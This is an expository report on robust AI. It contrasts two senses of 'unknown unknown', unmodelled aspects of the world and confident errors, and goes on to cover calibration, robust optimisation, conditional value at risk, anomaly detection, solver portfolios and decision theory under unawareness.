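# Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in robust AI

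## Two meanings of "unknown unknown" in AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) system acts on a model of part of the world, and no model covers everything. For example, a program that identifies birds from photographs may give nearly equal probability to two of the ten species on its list. Researchers call this a *known unknown*, meaning something uncertain that the system's model represents, so the system can reason about it. The program may also receive a photograph of an eleventh species that is not on its list, which many researchers call an *unknown unknown*. The distinction is part of the study of *robust* AI, meaning AI that keeps working acceptably when its model is wrong or incomplete.

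Since about 2011, a related line of machine-learning research has used "unknown unknown" differently, to mean any wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence. The two meanings overlap enough that readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other. A method that is good at finding confident wrong answers may still reveal nothing about eleventh species.

### Predictions, confidence and calibration

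Most of the systems in this literature are *predictive models*, which take an input, such as a photograph or a web page, and return a guess about it, usually a label from a fixed list. Engineers collect *training data*, which are correctly labeled examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches most of those labels, so the engineers don't write the rule for labeling inputs themselves.

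Along with the label, the model returns a *confidence*, a number between 0 and 1. A typical classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) computes a raw score for every label on its list and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these is the confidence. Nothing is left over for "none of these" unless the designers made that a label too. For example, a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a photograph of a teapot still divides the full 1 between cat and dog.

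People often use a model's confidence to decide which of its outputs to check. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a common routine in which a person checks whether a photograph shows a cat only if the model's confidence is low. This works as long as high-confidence answers are right, which they generally are, but it misses any high-confidence mistakes.

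How far to trust a model's confidence depends partly on its *calibration*. A model is calibrated if its predictions with confidence c are right a fraction c of the time, so about 800 of 1,000 labels with confidence 0.8 should be right. If only 600 are right, the model is overconfident at that level by 0.2. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) expresses this gap as Δ for each confidence level p. For p above one half, a model is calibrated at p when Δ is zero, overconfident when Δ is positive and underconfident when Δ is negative.

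The same paper cautions that calibration is an average. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 photographs in the earlier example show white dogs, and that the model calls all of them cats but labels 800 of the other 900 correctly. It is still perfectly calibrated at 0.8, because it is right 800 times in 1,000. Researchers use the term *blind spot* for a set of similar inputs, like these white dogs, on which a model is confidently and systematically wrong. The average also holds only for a particular mix of inputs. If the model is used at a kennel where half the photographs show white dogs, and nothing else changes, it will be right about 444 times in 1,000 at the same stated confidence of 0.8.

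### From weapons contracts to machine learning

Engineers used the phrase "unknown unknown", or similar ones, decades before AI researchers did. The historical office of the US Office of the Secretary of Defense describes a 1968 aerospace industry study of why weapons programmes kept overrunning their budgets. Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, who took part in the study, separated two kinds of technical unknown. A contractor is aware of the first kind, expects to solve them, and can estimate their cost fairly precisely. Drake called the second kind "unanticipated unknowns", and nobody could estimate their cost. For example, brakes of standard carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate for the C-5A transport aircraft, so the builders had to develop new ones of beryllium. Also in 1968, Lieutenant General William Bunker used the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" for the technical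 problems of complex weapons. The industry came to shorten the second term to "unk-unks".

The phrase reached a wide public on 12 February 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, used it at a press briefing. A reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that there was no evidence of a direct link. According to CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld answered that there are known knowns and known unknowns, "But there're also unknown unknowns; the ones we don't know we don't know." Rumsfeld added that these tend to be the difficult ones, but declined to say whether the Iraqi question was itself an unknown unknown. The "we" in that sentence refers to a government, as it referred to a contractor in Drake's, and neither use involves a machine.

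Two lines of work brought the idea into AI. One started from the *open world*, which in logic means only that a statement can be true whether or not any particular observer knows it. Horvitz (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), widened the term to cover systems built on the assumption that their representations and inferences are incomplete, with machinery that tries to cope with this. In a closed world, by contrast, such as a chessboard, the designers can list everything that may happen. In current use, an open world is a setting where kinds of objects, events or hazards can occur that the designers did not list.

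Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, centred his 2016 AAAI presidential address on known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The printed version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), also uses them to divide the history of AI into periods. From 1958 to 1984, AI dealt with known knowns. Programs proved theorems and played checkers in fully specified worlds, and any uncertainty came from unfinished computation, which more search could resolve. Around 1980, researchers turned to problems such as medical diagnosis, where a program has to infer a hidden disease from symptoms and laboratory tests. This began the period of known unknowns, and probability theory became its main tool. Dietterich believed that a third period, of unknown unknowns, had just begun.

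The other line grew out of a commercial problem. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) opens with Rumsfeld's words, then describes a firm whose classifier looks for hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. Less than 0.1 per cent of pages contain hate speech, and if the classifier passes one of them as harmless, the firm will usually never find out. A fuller version of the paper followed in 2015, and the NYU Center for Data Science summarised its subject as how well people can look for the blind spots of machine-learning techniques. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) adopted the 2015 paper's vocabulary and built an algorithm to look for these blind spots. Horvitz is one of their co-authors, so the two lines were closely connected, which may help explain why they use the same phrase for different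 things.

### The two definitions

Dietterich defines known unknowns as "those uncertain aspects of the world about which the computer can reason explicitly" and unknown unknowns as "those aspects of the world that are not captured by the system's models". In the period of probability theory, designers handled known unknowns by choosing the uncertain variables, such as a patient's possible diseases and symptoms, and defining a joint probability distribution over them, which assigns a probability to every combination of values. The program then conditioned on what it observed. Given a fever and a certain blood count, for example, it computed the probability of each disease. A disease with a probability of 0.1 is a known unknown, while a disease missing from the list of variables is an unknown unknown, because it has no probability in the model and conditioning cannot give it one.

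Dietterich also distinguishes errors in what a model represents, such as a robot's slightly wrong estimate of its own position, from aspects of the world that the model leaves out. He lists robustness to each as a separate requirement for high-stakes systems. His address presents eight technical ideas, four for known unknowns and four for unknown unknowns.

Lakkaraju and colleagues define unknown unknowns by the model's output. They are the data points for which "the model is highly confident about its predictions but is actually wrong". To make this exact, let s(x) be the confidence that the model attaches to its label for an input x, and let o(x) be the true label, which the researchers get from an *oracle*, usually a person whom they can consult a limited number of times. The system's designer chooses a threshold, τ. An input x is then an unknown unknown if

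s(x) > τ and the model's label for x differs from o(x).

The paper further limits its search to one "critical class" in which false alarms are a serious problem, but its definition does not depend on that limit. Attenberg and colleagues had used a sliding scale instead of a threshold. They paid people to find pages that the classifier got wrong, and paid more when the classifier's confidence was higher, so a mistake made at 75 per cent confidence earned less than one made near 100. Both groups were mainly concerned with errors that a model makes with high confidence.

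Because the two meanings differ so much, this report gives each its own name. An *unmodelled unknown* is Dietterich's sense, an aspect of the world that the system's model does not represent. A *confident error* is the other sense, a wrong prediction with confidence above τ. Some later literature also uses plainer terms. For example, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes the errors directly in its title instead of using Rumsfeld's phrase.

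An unmodelled unknown is a relation between a model and the world, and it can exist before the system makes any predictions, whereas a confident error is an event, a particular answer to a particular input. Given an oracle and a value of τ, anyone can count the confident errors in a test set, but counting unmodelled unknowns in this way is impossible because it would require a list of what the model leaves out.

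"Known unknown" also has two meanings. Lakkaraju and colleagues use it for inputs on which the model has low confidence and makes an error, whereas a known unknown in Dietterich's sense need not lead to an error. If a diagnostic program gives two diseases equal odds and happens to name the right one, the case is a known unknown only in Dietterich's sense.

### Cases that separate them

The best-known example of a confident error comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues, who imagine a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs. Its training data contain black dogs, white cats and brown cats, and its features are colour, nose shape, whiskers and eye shape. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these data, so the learning algorithm may use only colour. The model then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

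Whether the white dog is also an unmodelled unknown depends on what counts as the model. If the model is its list of labels and features, the white dog is a confident error but not an unmodelled unknown, because "dog" and white are on the list and nose shape was available. If the model is the learned rule, a good deal is missing, because the rule uses nothing that marks this animal as a dog. Lakkaraju and colleagues seem to favour the second reading, since they trace confident errors to "model incompleteness" and say that these errors typically arise from a mismatch between the training data and the cases the model is used on.

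Suppose that a calibrated model labels a large batch of blurred photographs of two common birds, both well represented in its training data, with a confidence of 0.8. One label in five will be wrong. If the designer has set τ at 0.7, every wrong label is a confident error, even though the model leaves out nothing relevant and its confidence already reflected this error rate. In Dietterich's vocabulary, these errors are known unknowns. If the designer raised τ to 0.9, they would no longer count as confident errors, although the model and the photographs would be the same. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) accordingly treats a certain number of such errors at each confidence level as something to expect and plan for.

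The opposite case can arise in one of Dietterich's own projects. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a project to judge the health of streams by counting the small invertebrates that live in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the team trained an image classifier that reached about 90 per cent accuracy. But about 1,200 species of freshwater insect live in the United States and some 76,000 worldwide, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves and rubbish. If the net brought up an insect from outside the 54 groups, the classifier might give it 0.4 for one kind of stonefly, 0.35 for another and the remainder to various other groups. The insect is an unmodelled unknown, and its label must be wrong because the right one is not among the 54. But 0.4 is below any sensible τ, so the classifier has not made a confident error.

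By the definitions of Lakkaraju and colleagues, this insect is a *known* unknown, because the model erred at low confidence. By Dietterich's, it is an unknown unknown. The blurred bird was the reverse, an unknown unknown by Lakkaraju and colleagues' definitions and a known unknown by Dietterich's. The insect's low score is still useful, since it may prompt a review by a person who can see that the animal is new. But the score doesn't show why the model is uncertain. A specimen that is plainly one of two listed stoneflies, but too muddy to tell which, could produce much the same scores.

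A new species does not always get a low score. If the classifier had given the stray insect 0.95 for a familiar stonefly, the insect would have been both an unmodelled unknown and a confident error. The hate-speech classifier may make many errors that are both. Attenberg and colleagues ask whether the model misses some sort of hate speech that its builders did not consider, and they mention hatred of dwarves and hatred of data miners as real examples. The model can score such a page as harmless precisely because nobody thought to include anything like it in the training data. Such cases are probably why the two senses are so easy to confuse.

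Some unmodelled unknowns produce no wrong label. Dietterich describes an automated car that has to keep at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's measured distance from the pedestrian never falls below two metres, so its records contain no violation. They also don't show that there would have been one if the pedestrian had stood still. A search for confident errors would miss this event because there is no wrong label for an oracle to correct.

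### Whose ignorance?

In Rumsfeld's version, the same people lack the knowledge and are unaware of lacking it. An AI system, however, may lack knowledge that its designers have, and the designers may lack knowledge that others have. Dietterich draws the situation as four nested regions. The innermost is the *task*, the space of problems that the system has to handle. The next is the *modelled universe*, everything that the system's categories and features can represent. The third is the *known universe*, which is what the designer knows, and the outermost is the *possible universe*, a presumably unbounded space of further possibilities. In a narrow system such as the insect classifier, the two inner regions coincide because the system can represent only its 54 groups.

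A category can be "unmodelled" in at least two ways. A fifty-fifth group of insects is outside the modelled universe but inside the known one. The entomologists could have named hundreds of examples, but they left them out because specimens take work to collect. For a program that read chest X-rays in 2018, COVID-19 was outside the known universe too, so even the most careful designers could not have listed it. Dietterich's remedy for a new category is to collect examples and retrain the model, which is possible at any time for the fifty-fifth group but only after patients have fallen ill for COVID-19.

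The drawing has no region for things that the designer doesn't know but somebody else does. One of Dietterich's other examples, the Onewheel, belongs there. It is a motorised board that balances its rider on a single wheel. The designers of an automated car may not have planned for it because they had never heard of it, but its inventors and first customers knew about it. The difference matters in practice to a safety engineer because outsiders can tell a designer about a Onewheel, whereas nobody in 2018 could have told one about COVID-19.

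Confident errors involve a narrower kind of ignorance. The definition compares the model's label with a true label, which somebody has to supply. Attenberg and colleagues assume that nobody would dispute the truth about each case if it were known. The ignorance is therefore the model's, and perhaps also the designer's, since the designer does not know where the errors lie. It cannot be everyone's, because the oracle can recognise a white dog or a hateful page on sight. So a search for confident errors can find things outside the modelled universe, and even things the designer did not know about, but only if the person checking the answers can recognise them.

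The regions also shift as systems change. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from an enormous body of human writing, and Dietterich puts their modelled universe at nearly the size of the known one. A fifty-fifth group of insects is no longer much of a problem for a system trained on entomology books. The unmodelled unknowns that remain are mostly things the designers don't know either. But Dietterich adds that the knowledge such models acquire may be unreliable, so confident errors do not decrease at the same rate as unmodelled unknowns. A model can still give a confident wrong answer about an insect that it represents in detail.

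## Why every model is incomplete, and where robust optimisation stops

Dietterich argues that nobody can make a model complete, and that a designer with limited data shouldn't try. In his view, an entomologist could photograph a fifty-fifth group and retrain the insect classifier, then do the same for a fifty-sixth, and never finish. If he is right, every AI system has to act on an incomplete model, and designers need to know what they can still guarantee.

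### The potato in the tailpipe

AI researchers have long had names for two versions of this difficulty. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. In Dietterich's example, a car will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery, working components and no potato in the tailpipe. Adding the potato to the list still leaves out other obstructions, such as a rag or a wasps' nest. The *ramification problem* is that nobody can list every consequence of an action. Starting the car also warms the garage, and it may wake a cat asleep on the engine.

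A programmer can shorten the list by writing that the engine will start if nothing unusual prevents it. That makes the rule true, but the program can't check the condition, because the rule doesn't specify which unusual things to look for.

Dietterich's other argument is about data. He summarises the theory of machine learning, roughly, as

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ size of the training data.

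By this rule, a model that is ten times as complex needs ten times as many examples to reach the same error rate, so a model of everything would need an enormous number. Dietterich (2017) concludes in his lecture slides, *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, that when the sample is small, "We must deliberately oversimplify our models!" The designer therefore leaves some things out deliberately and could name them.

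The argument from data is the weaker of the two. A more complex model needs more data, and a team with enough data can build one. Large language models are trained on so much data that few insects now fall outside what they cover. More data helps less with the potato in the tailpipe. Examples of it surely appear in a language model's training text, but whatever list of obstacles the model has learned is still finite.

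Neither argument shows that the omissions matter. A chess program plays no worse for leaving out the weather. A designer only needs to model everything relevant to the task, but it is hard to know what is relevant before something goes wrong.

AI researchers call this the *frame problem*. Fauriat, an engineer at CEA, the French atomic energy commission, reviews it in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), and discloses that Anthropic's model Claude generated the prose under the author's direction. The review starts with an analyst who wants to predict a quantity Y. The analyst picks some variables and works out how likely each value of Y is, given the values of those variables. To pick them well, the analyst must already have some idea of what could influence Y, which is part of what the analysis was supposed to find out.

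Fauriat separates three kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty, such as the next roll of a die, is variation that the analyst treats as irreducible. *Epistemic* uncertainty, such as whether the die is loaded, would shrink with more information. *Ontological* uncertainty is about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables and categories. The first two are known unknowns, and the third is close to what this report calls an unmodelled unknown. Fauriat's main claim is that whatever the analyst left out "does not appear at all", even as a wider error bar. The review illustrates this with a turkey that is fed every morning. The turkey grows more confident with each feed, as a sound statistical procedure would recommend, and is most confident just before it is killed for the holiday.

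Fauriat argues that any procedure for checking whether a model is complete enough would have the same problem as the model, because it too would have a finite list of things to check. In support, the review cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. It concedes that its conclusion goes beyond what the theorems formally establish. The argument is therefore informal, though I know of no procedure that escapes the problem.

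The historical cases in the review are less convincing. Fauriat says that the analysis before the *Challenger* disaster did not include, "with sufficient salience", the effect of cold on the shuttle's O-ring seals, and that risk models before 2008 never produced a scenario in which mortgages failed together across regions. Fauriat later says that the problem in these same cases was not a lack of information, and blames institutions that suppressed doubts. If people had doubts to suppress, some of them had already thought of the danger, even though the calculation left it out.

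A system can examine its own frame to a limited extent, because an internal check can sometimes reveal that something is missing, although it can never certify that the frame is complete. The turkey had no warning, but a low score from the insect classifier can serve as one.

### Planning against an adversary

Four of Dietterich's eight ideas are for known unknowns, and he connects them by imagining an adversary. The adversary sets the uncertain quantities as harmfully as possible, within limits, and the designer looks for the plan that does best against it. Ordinary optimisation treats the model as exact. Its best plan often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, where a small error in the model can make the plan fail.

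Take a bakery with ten hours of oven time, where a batch of bread and a batch of cakes each need one hour. Let x₁ and x₂ be the numbers of batches, and a and b the baking times. The bakery wants to make x₁ + x₂ as large as possible, subject to

a·x₁ + b·x₂ ≤ 10.

This is a *linear program*, because the goal and the constraint are both linear in x₁ and x₂. With a = b = 1, the bakery can plan ten batches. Suppose either time may run over by up to a quarter of an hour. If an adversary can lengthen both, the bakery can plan only eight.

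Guarding against the worst value of every parameter at once often gives very poor plans, so researchers in *robust optimisation* limit the adversary's total changes to a budget, B. With B = 0.25, the adversary can add a quarter of an hour to each batch of bread, or to each batch of cakes, or divide the delay between them. The bakery's best plan is then about 4.44 batches of each, or 8.89 in all, since 4.44 × 1.25 + 4.44 = 10. By solving the problem for several values of B, a planner can see how much output the bakery loses as protection increases. If linear constraints define the uncertainty, the robust problem is still a linear program, which a computer can solve easily.

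No value of B protects the bakery against running out of flour, because the program has no constraint for flour. Fauriat makes a similar point about engineers' safety factors. Designing a structure for 1.5 times the expected load helps with heavy loads, but may do nothing about a kind of failure the analyst never listed.

*Regularisation*, which nearly all machine learning uses, can hide an adversary of the same sort. An algorithm that only minimises its errors on the training data may fit accidents in those data and do badly on new ones. Engineers therefore add a penalty and minimise

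total loss on the training data + λ‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ measures the complexity of the model h, for example by the size of its coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and as λ grows without limit every coefficient shrinks to zero.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved the connection for the *support vector machine*, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Each training example has a position x and a label y, either +1 or −1. Its loss is

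max[1 − y(⟨w, x⟩ + b), 0],

where w and b fix the boundary. The loss is zero only if the example lies on the correct side with some room to spare. Now let an adversary move the examples by a total distance of at most c. Moving one example a distance d raises its loss by at most d‖w‖, so all the moves together add at most c‖w‖. The adversary can also reach that maximum. If no boundary separates the classes perfectly, at least one example is on the wrong side and already has a positive loss, and spending the whole budget on that example adds exactly c‖w‖. The worst possible loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖, which is the regularised objective with λ = c. An engineer who tunes λ is setting an adversary's budget.

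The equivalence holds only when no boundary separates the training data perfectly. In some widely used versions of the machine, a perfect boundary always exists, and the penalty is only an upper bound on the harm. The standard penalty also assumes that disturbances are equally likely in every direction. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor suggest studying how the data vary before choosing a penalty.

This adversary can change a photograph of a cat into an image unlike any in the training data, so the method offers some protection against unfamiliar inputs. But it doesn't change the labels, so if the two classes are cats and dogs, it can produce an unusual cat but not an object outside both classes, such as a teapot.

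*Robust inference* applies the same caution to conclusions. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the designer treats the model's probabilities as uncertain, samples many plausible sets of them given the data, and picks an action that works well across those sets. A *credal network* uses sets of probability distributions, although exact calculation is generally intractable. For diagnosis, Adnan Darwiche and collaborators choose the test most likely to lead to a conclusion that further tests would not change. All these methods start from a list of variables, so they cannot account for a disease missing from that list.

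### Conditional value at risk

The remaining idea concerns decisions made over many steps, which are usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*. An agent observes the current state, chooses an action by a fixed rule called its *policy*, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with some probability. Planners normally look for the policy with the highest expected total reward, but a good average can include disastrous outcomes. Dietterich mentions managing an endangered species, where the expected reward might look good even though the species goes extinct 25 per cent of the time.

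*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean of the worst α share of outcomes, so at α = 0.1 it is the mean of the worst tenth. In one of Dietterich's illustrations, choosing the policy by CVaR raises the mean of the worst tenth from 3.06 to 3.94 but gives up many of the best outcomes.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that this kind of caution also protects against errors in the model. In the paper, an adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor δ. The new probabilities must still sum to 1, and the product of the factors along any path must not exceed a budget, η. The expected result under the worst such changes equals the CVaR at α = 1/η.

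The proof multiplies the factors along each path to get a single factor for the whole path, which lies between 0 and η. These path factors average 1 when weighted by the original probabilities. CVaR is also standardly defined as the worst expectation under a reweighting of this kind, with factors between 0 and 1/α, so the two quantities match when η = 1/α. (A path factor can be split back into factors for single steps only if the adversary's choices can depend on the path so far.) Dietterich's slides give the budget as α, which must be a slip, since factors that average 1 cannot all be below 1.

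For example, in a one-step choice, policy A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while policy B always returns 6. Their means are 9 and 6, so an ordinary planner picks A. The adversary does the most harm to A by multiplying the probability of the zero by η, which lowers A's expected return to 10 × (1 − 0.1η), or 10 − η. B has only one outcome, whose probability must stay at 1, so the adversary cannot lower its return.

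| Budget η | Share α = 1/η | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |

Each figure in the last two columns is both the policy's CVaR at α and its worst-case mean against a budget of η. In the bottom row, the worst tenth of A's outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0. The adversary can also reduce A's mean to 0 by raising the probability of a zero from 0.1 to 1. A planner who wants protection against budgets above 4 should choose B.

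Chow and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. A robot had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and at each step it had a 5 per cent chance of moving in a random direction. They used the same map to compute one policy with the best average and another with the best CVaR at α = 0.11. They then shifted each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half, so that the map was wrong, and ran each policy 400 times. The average policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy performed about 4 per cent worse.

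That is a large gain for a small loss, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee it. The adversary in the theorem can change the probabilities of moves, but it cannot put an obstacle in a cell that the map shows as free. The cautious policy probably did well because it kept its distance from the mapped obstacles, and the real ones were never more than a cell from those. Both policies might have hit an obstacle in the middle of ground the map showed as open.

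Finding the policy with the best CVaR has also turned out to be harder than Chow and colleagues believed. Their paper included a planning algorithm and a proof that it found the best policy, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted the proof with a small counterexample. The algorithm lets the adversary commit first and then picks the best action for each state, whereas a real policy has to be fixed before the adversary responds. Swapping the order can make the achievable result look better than it is, and greater numerical precision doesn't correct this. By 2023, several groups had built on the algorithm, including one working on motion planning for automated vehicles.

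Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examined the failure further and showed that the method can overestimate the true CVaR of the policy it returns. A planner who trusted the algorithm's figure could therefore have believed a policy safer than it was. They also found a process in which no single policy of the kind the method looks for is best at every starting value of α. Neither paper overturns the equivalence between CVaR and the adversary or the simulated failure counts.

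### Multiplying zero

The equivalence has a limit that better algorithms will not remove. Write p(s) for the probability that the model gives to an outcome s, v(s) for its value and δ(s) for the adversary's factor. The expected return after the adversary's changes is

Σ p(s) · δ(s) · v(s), summed over all outcomes s.

If the model omits an outcome, then p(s) = 0, so p(s) · δ(s) = 0 for any factor the adversary can choose. The outcome adds nothing to the sum, however terrible it is. Godbout and Durand note in passing that a multiplicative change only affects events with nonzero probability. The same is true of the definition that Hau and colleagues use, where the adversary picks new probabilities ξ subject to αξ ≤ q. Here q is the original probability, so ξ must be 0 wherever q is 0.

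Increasing the budget η doesn't let the adversary give any probability to an outcome that the model omits, although at η = 1,000,000 it can make a one-in-a-million outcome certain. As η grows without limit, CVaR approaches the worst outcome to which the model gives a nonzero probability. *Entropic value at risk*, a related measure that limits the adversary differently, has the same gap, because its definition also bars the adversary from giving probability to an outcome that had none.

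Suppose policy B has a flaw nobody thought of, which makes it return −100 one time in twenty. Its true mean is 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7. Its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −47, because half of the worst tenth of returns are −100 and the other half are 6. The planner's calculation still gives 6 at every budget. A planner who chose B for safety would therefore get a far worse tail than A's, and increasing η would only make B look like a better choice.

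A designer can avoid the zero by setting aside a small probability for "something else". If B has a 0.01 chance of returning −100 in the model, an adversary with η = 10 can raise that to 0.1, and B's worst case falls from 6 to −4.6. But the designer had to invent both the 0.01 and the −100, and the result is only as reliable as those two numbers. How to choose such numbers, or do without them, is a question for decision theory.

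An adversary that only multiplies can't change a zero, but other adversaries have different limits. The bakery adversary adds to the parameters, so it could turn a coefficient of 0 into 0.25, but it can't add a missing constraint. The support vector machine adversary can put an example where there was none, but it can't supply a missing label. In each case, the designer's guarantee of a good result is worth having, but it covers only the set of possibilities that somebody wrote down.

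### What the other four ideas assume

Dietterich's remaining ideas are for unmodelled unknowns, and none has a theorem like the one for CVaR. The most direct is to have the system detect that its model has failed before it acts. Learning theory guarantees a classifier's accuracy only when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A photograph of a twig comes from outside that distribution, but the insect classifier can only label it as an insect. A separate detector can compute an anomaly score, A(x), which is higher the less an input resembles the training data, and reject any input that scores above a threshold t. However, the detectors that researchers have tested make many mistakes.

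Dietterich's slides list other warning signs. A program that reads English text can compare how often it reports each letter with the letter's usual frequency. A planner's estimate of success should rise as it nears the goal, so a falling estimate may mean the world has changed. ALVINN, an automatic steering system from the early 1990s, used its neural network to reconstruct the camera image as well as choose a steering command. A poor reconstruction could mean the road was unfamiliar.

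These methods can flag something that nobody listed, which robust optimisation against an adversary with a budget cannot do. But they still assume that the new thing changes a quantity somebody chose to measure. Dietterich's team found that black-and-white images were enough to tell the known insects apart, but that colour was very useful for spotting new ones. A designer who kept only the features needed for the original task would have discarded the colour information that helped detect new insects.

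Detection also helps only if there is time to respond and a safe action to take. One standard method compares the latest k inputs with the k before them, so it detects a change only after a delay of about k inputs. A laboratory can set aside an unfamiliar insect for an expert to identify, but a car at speed cannot wait for an expert to identify an object in the road.

*Causal models* are meant to keep working when circumstances change. A program might learn that cars start more often when the garage light is on, since drivers switch it on before they leave. That pattern breaks down in an outdoor car park, but the link between the battery and the starter motor still holds. Researchers have worked out formal conditions under which causal knowledge carries over to a new setting, and Dietterich adds that causal models can be easier to learn. The prediction carries over only if the relevant causal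 variables are the same in both places. Fauriat points out that the analyst has to choose the variables, the arrows between them and the possible interventions before the mathematics applies. A diagram that correctly describes the battery, starter and fuel pump will still wrongly predict that a car with a potato in its exhaust pipe starts, because it leaves out the exhaust.

A *portfolio* combines several methods, so that when one fails another may work. Dietterich takes the idea from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought that people are robust because they usually know more than one way to do a thing. Dietterich's main example is a program for the *satisfiability problem* (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets all the logical conditions in a list. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) observed that no SAT solver is best on all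 problems, so their program, *SATzilla*, chooses a solver for each problem.

In the version that Dietterich describes, SATzilla first runs one solver for 5 seconds, which solves 40 to 45 per cent of the problems. It then runs another for 2 seconds, which solves a further 5 to 14 per cent. If both fail, it computes 48 features of the problem, such as the ratio of conditions to variables, and a learned classifier picks one of seven solvers to run for the remaining time. On a benchmark of 1,490 problems with a limit of 1,200 seconds each, the best single solver solved 80 per cent and SATzilla solved 92 per cent, while always choosing the best solver for each problem would have solved them all. An earlier version won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition.

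The gain is real, but it is less clear that SATzilla deals with *unmodelled* unknowns. Dietterich says that it does well without explicitly representing its uncertainty about which solver is best. But the journal version of *SATzilla* describes a model that predicts each solver's running time from the problem's features and the solver's past performance. Uncertainty about which of seven listed solvers will be fastest therefore looks like a known unknown. The method also takes a distribution of problems as an input, so it assumes that future problems will resemble past ones.

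Later work suggests that this assumption stops holding over time. In *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024*, Shavit and Hoos (2024) had to update the portfolio's model of the problems, reworking its feature extraction to cope with larger formulas and newer solvers. On problems from recent competitions, their version closed up to 15 times as much of the gap between the best single solver and a perfect chooser.

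Unlike most AI systems, SATzilla can also verify its success, because a solver that finds a satisfying assignment can check it against the conditions. A committee of image classifiers has no such check, and if all its members were trained on the same 54 groups, they may all give the same wrong stonefly label.

Dietterich would like AI systems to have portfolios of knowledge as well as of algorithms. Minsky noted that a child can recognise a toy arch by its structure, two uprights with a block across the top, or by its use, because you have to change hands to push a toy car through it. A system with both descriptions might recognise an arch with a very unusual shape. Using several descriptions seems a better answer to unmodelled unknowns than running more solvers, because the descriptions can fail for different reasons, but at least one must still fit the new case.

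The last idea is to *expand the model*. Dietterich thinks current systems fail mainly because they have "a model of almost nothing", and he cites long efforts to do better, such as the hand-built common-sense database Cyc and Google's knowledge graph. Every addition can also introduce an error, which the system's reasoning may spread, so a larger model can be less accurate than a smaller one. By his rule about complexity, a larger model also needs more data. Search engines can manage this because they answer millions of queries a day and their engineers can find and remove the errors. The operator of a power grid, who sees few blackouts, gets much less of that feedback. Expanding the model also fills only the gaps that someone has noticed.

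Fauriat thinks a new consideration can enter a model only if somebody with a different view points it out or the system comes across it by exploring. Exploring may be too dangerous where mistakes can do serious harm. Dietterich has moved in a similar direction, arguing in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a *high-reliability organisation*. Social scientists developed that term by studying how the operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and power grids avoid accidents. These organisations examine near misses as well as failures, keep asking whether known causes explain what a system is doing, and practise improvising. They can do this without a list of every hazard, but somebody has to notice the near misses. In Dietterich's example of the pedestrian who jumps out of the way,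 the car's own records would contain nothing to examine.

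## Decision theory for possibilities nobody has conceived

A designer who sets aside a probability of 0.01 for "something else" needs a basis for that number. Economists, logicians and philosophers have studied this difficulty since the 1980s, mostly for human decision makers. They call the underlying condition *unawareness*. A person is unaware of a possibility if they have never thought of it, whereas someone who is uncertain has thought of it but doesn't know whether it holds.

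*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a client who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations will rule out the planned driveway. The example comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who hadn't foreseen this problem when planning a home. Economists care about such cases because two parties can't write a contract about an event that neither has thought of.

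Unawareness also differs from not understanding something. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but the question would never have occurred to her.

### How economists model knowledge

The usual model starts with a set Ω of *states*, each a complete description of one way things may be. An *event* is a set of states. For the roll of a die, Ω has six states, and "the number is even" is the event {2, 4, 6}. For each state ω, the model also lists the states a person would consider possible if ω were the true state. The person knows an event E at ω if every state on that list belongs to E. K(E) is the set of states at which the person knows E.

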